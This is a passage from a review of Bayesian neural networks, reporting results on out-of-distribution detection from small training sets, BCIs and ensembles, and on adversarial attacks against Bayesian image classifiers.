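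Weight distributions helped much more when training data were scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained a small convolutional network on 500 to 5,000 MNIST digits, once with SGD and once as a Bayesian network with the mixture prior that Blundell and colleagues recommend. The score was the entropy of the prediction, averaged over 500 sampled networks in the Bayesian case. The table gives the AUROC:

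| Foreign images | SGD, 500 digits | Bayesian, 500 | SGD, 5,000 digits | Bayesian, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.524 | 0.831 | 0.793 | 0.942 |
| Characters from 50 alphabets | 0.145 | 0.991 | 0.717 | 0.999 |
| Japanese characters | 0.662 | 0.753 | 0.840 | 0.951 |
| Letters A to J in many fonts | 0.542 | 0.857 | 0.825 | 0.932 |

The value of 0.145 is far below chance because the SGD network was usually more confident about the foreign characters than about the digits it was trained on. Some of the Bayesian network's advantage may come from regularisation, since Raina and Schmah tuned its prior and its accuracy with 500 digits was 92.6%, against 84.2% for SGD. With 5,000 digits the two accuracies were within one percentage point, but the Bayesian network still detected foreign images much better.

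The advantage nearly vanished with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC for SVHN was 0.911 with the Bayesian network's entropy and 0.908 with that of an ordinary fine-tuned network. Disagreement among the sampled networks, measured by mutual information, did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.790 for SVHN and only 0.564 for pictures of textures. In both sets of experiments, the best results on average came from the raw class scores, averaged over the sampled networks before conversion to probabilities, which do not use the disagreement. The result resembles that of Laurent and colleagues, who found almost no disagreement on SVHN among networks sampled from a single run of Bayes by Backprop.

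Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is harder outside the standard image collections. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tests classifiers that infer from brain recordings which movement a person is imagining, with some movements held out of training as out-of-distribution examples. Dropout did best on two of the three datasets, with median AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.74, and deep ensembles did best on the third, with 0.69. On the first dataset, using an ordinary network's confidence gave an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than chance.

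Giving each member of an ensemble its own weight distribution has mixed effects. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks. The Bayesian ensembles were better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, both with few members and with 10 or 20. On in-distribution data, they had a better log-likelihood with few members but made worse predictions with 10 or 20. No single inference method was best across datasets and models. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, an ensemble that averaged the weights from late in each training run did better than one that also sampled around those averages.

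### Deliberately perturbed inputs

Adversarial attacks are a harder test than random corruption because the attacker can choose the small input change that does the most damage. In 2020 Carbone and colleagues proved that Bayesian networks resist gradient-based attacks in the limit of very large networks and unlimited data, and several papers claimed similar protection in practice. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested the practical claim with fairly simple attacks and found Bayesian networks highly susceptible, including those whose weights were sampled with HMC. The attacks changed the predicted labels and also defeated the use of predictive uncertainty to detect perturbed or out-of-distribution inputs. Feng and colleagues attribute the earlier claims partly to conceptual and experimental errors. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes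 attacks on the uncertainty itself. In a variational network trained on MNIST, small perturbations could raise the entropy for digits and lower it for notMNIST letters, so that entropy no longer reliably separated the two. One defence is to include attacked inputs in the training data. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) applies this to variational networks, using either attacked inputs alone or an even mixture of attacked and clean ones.
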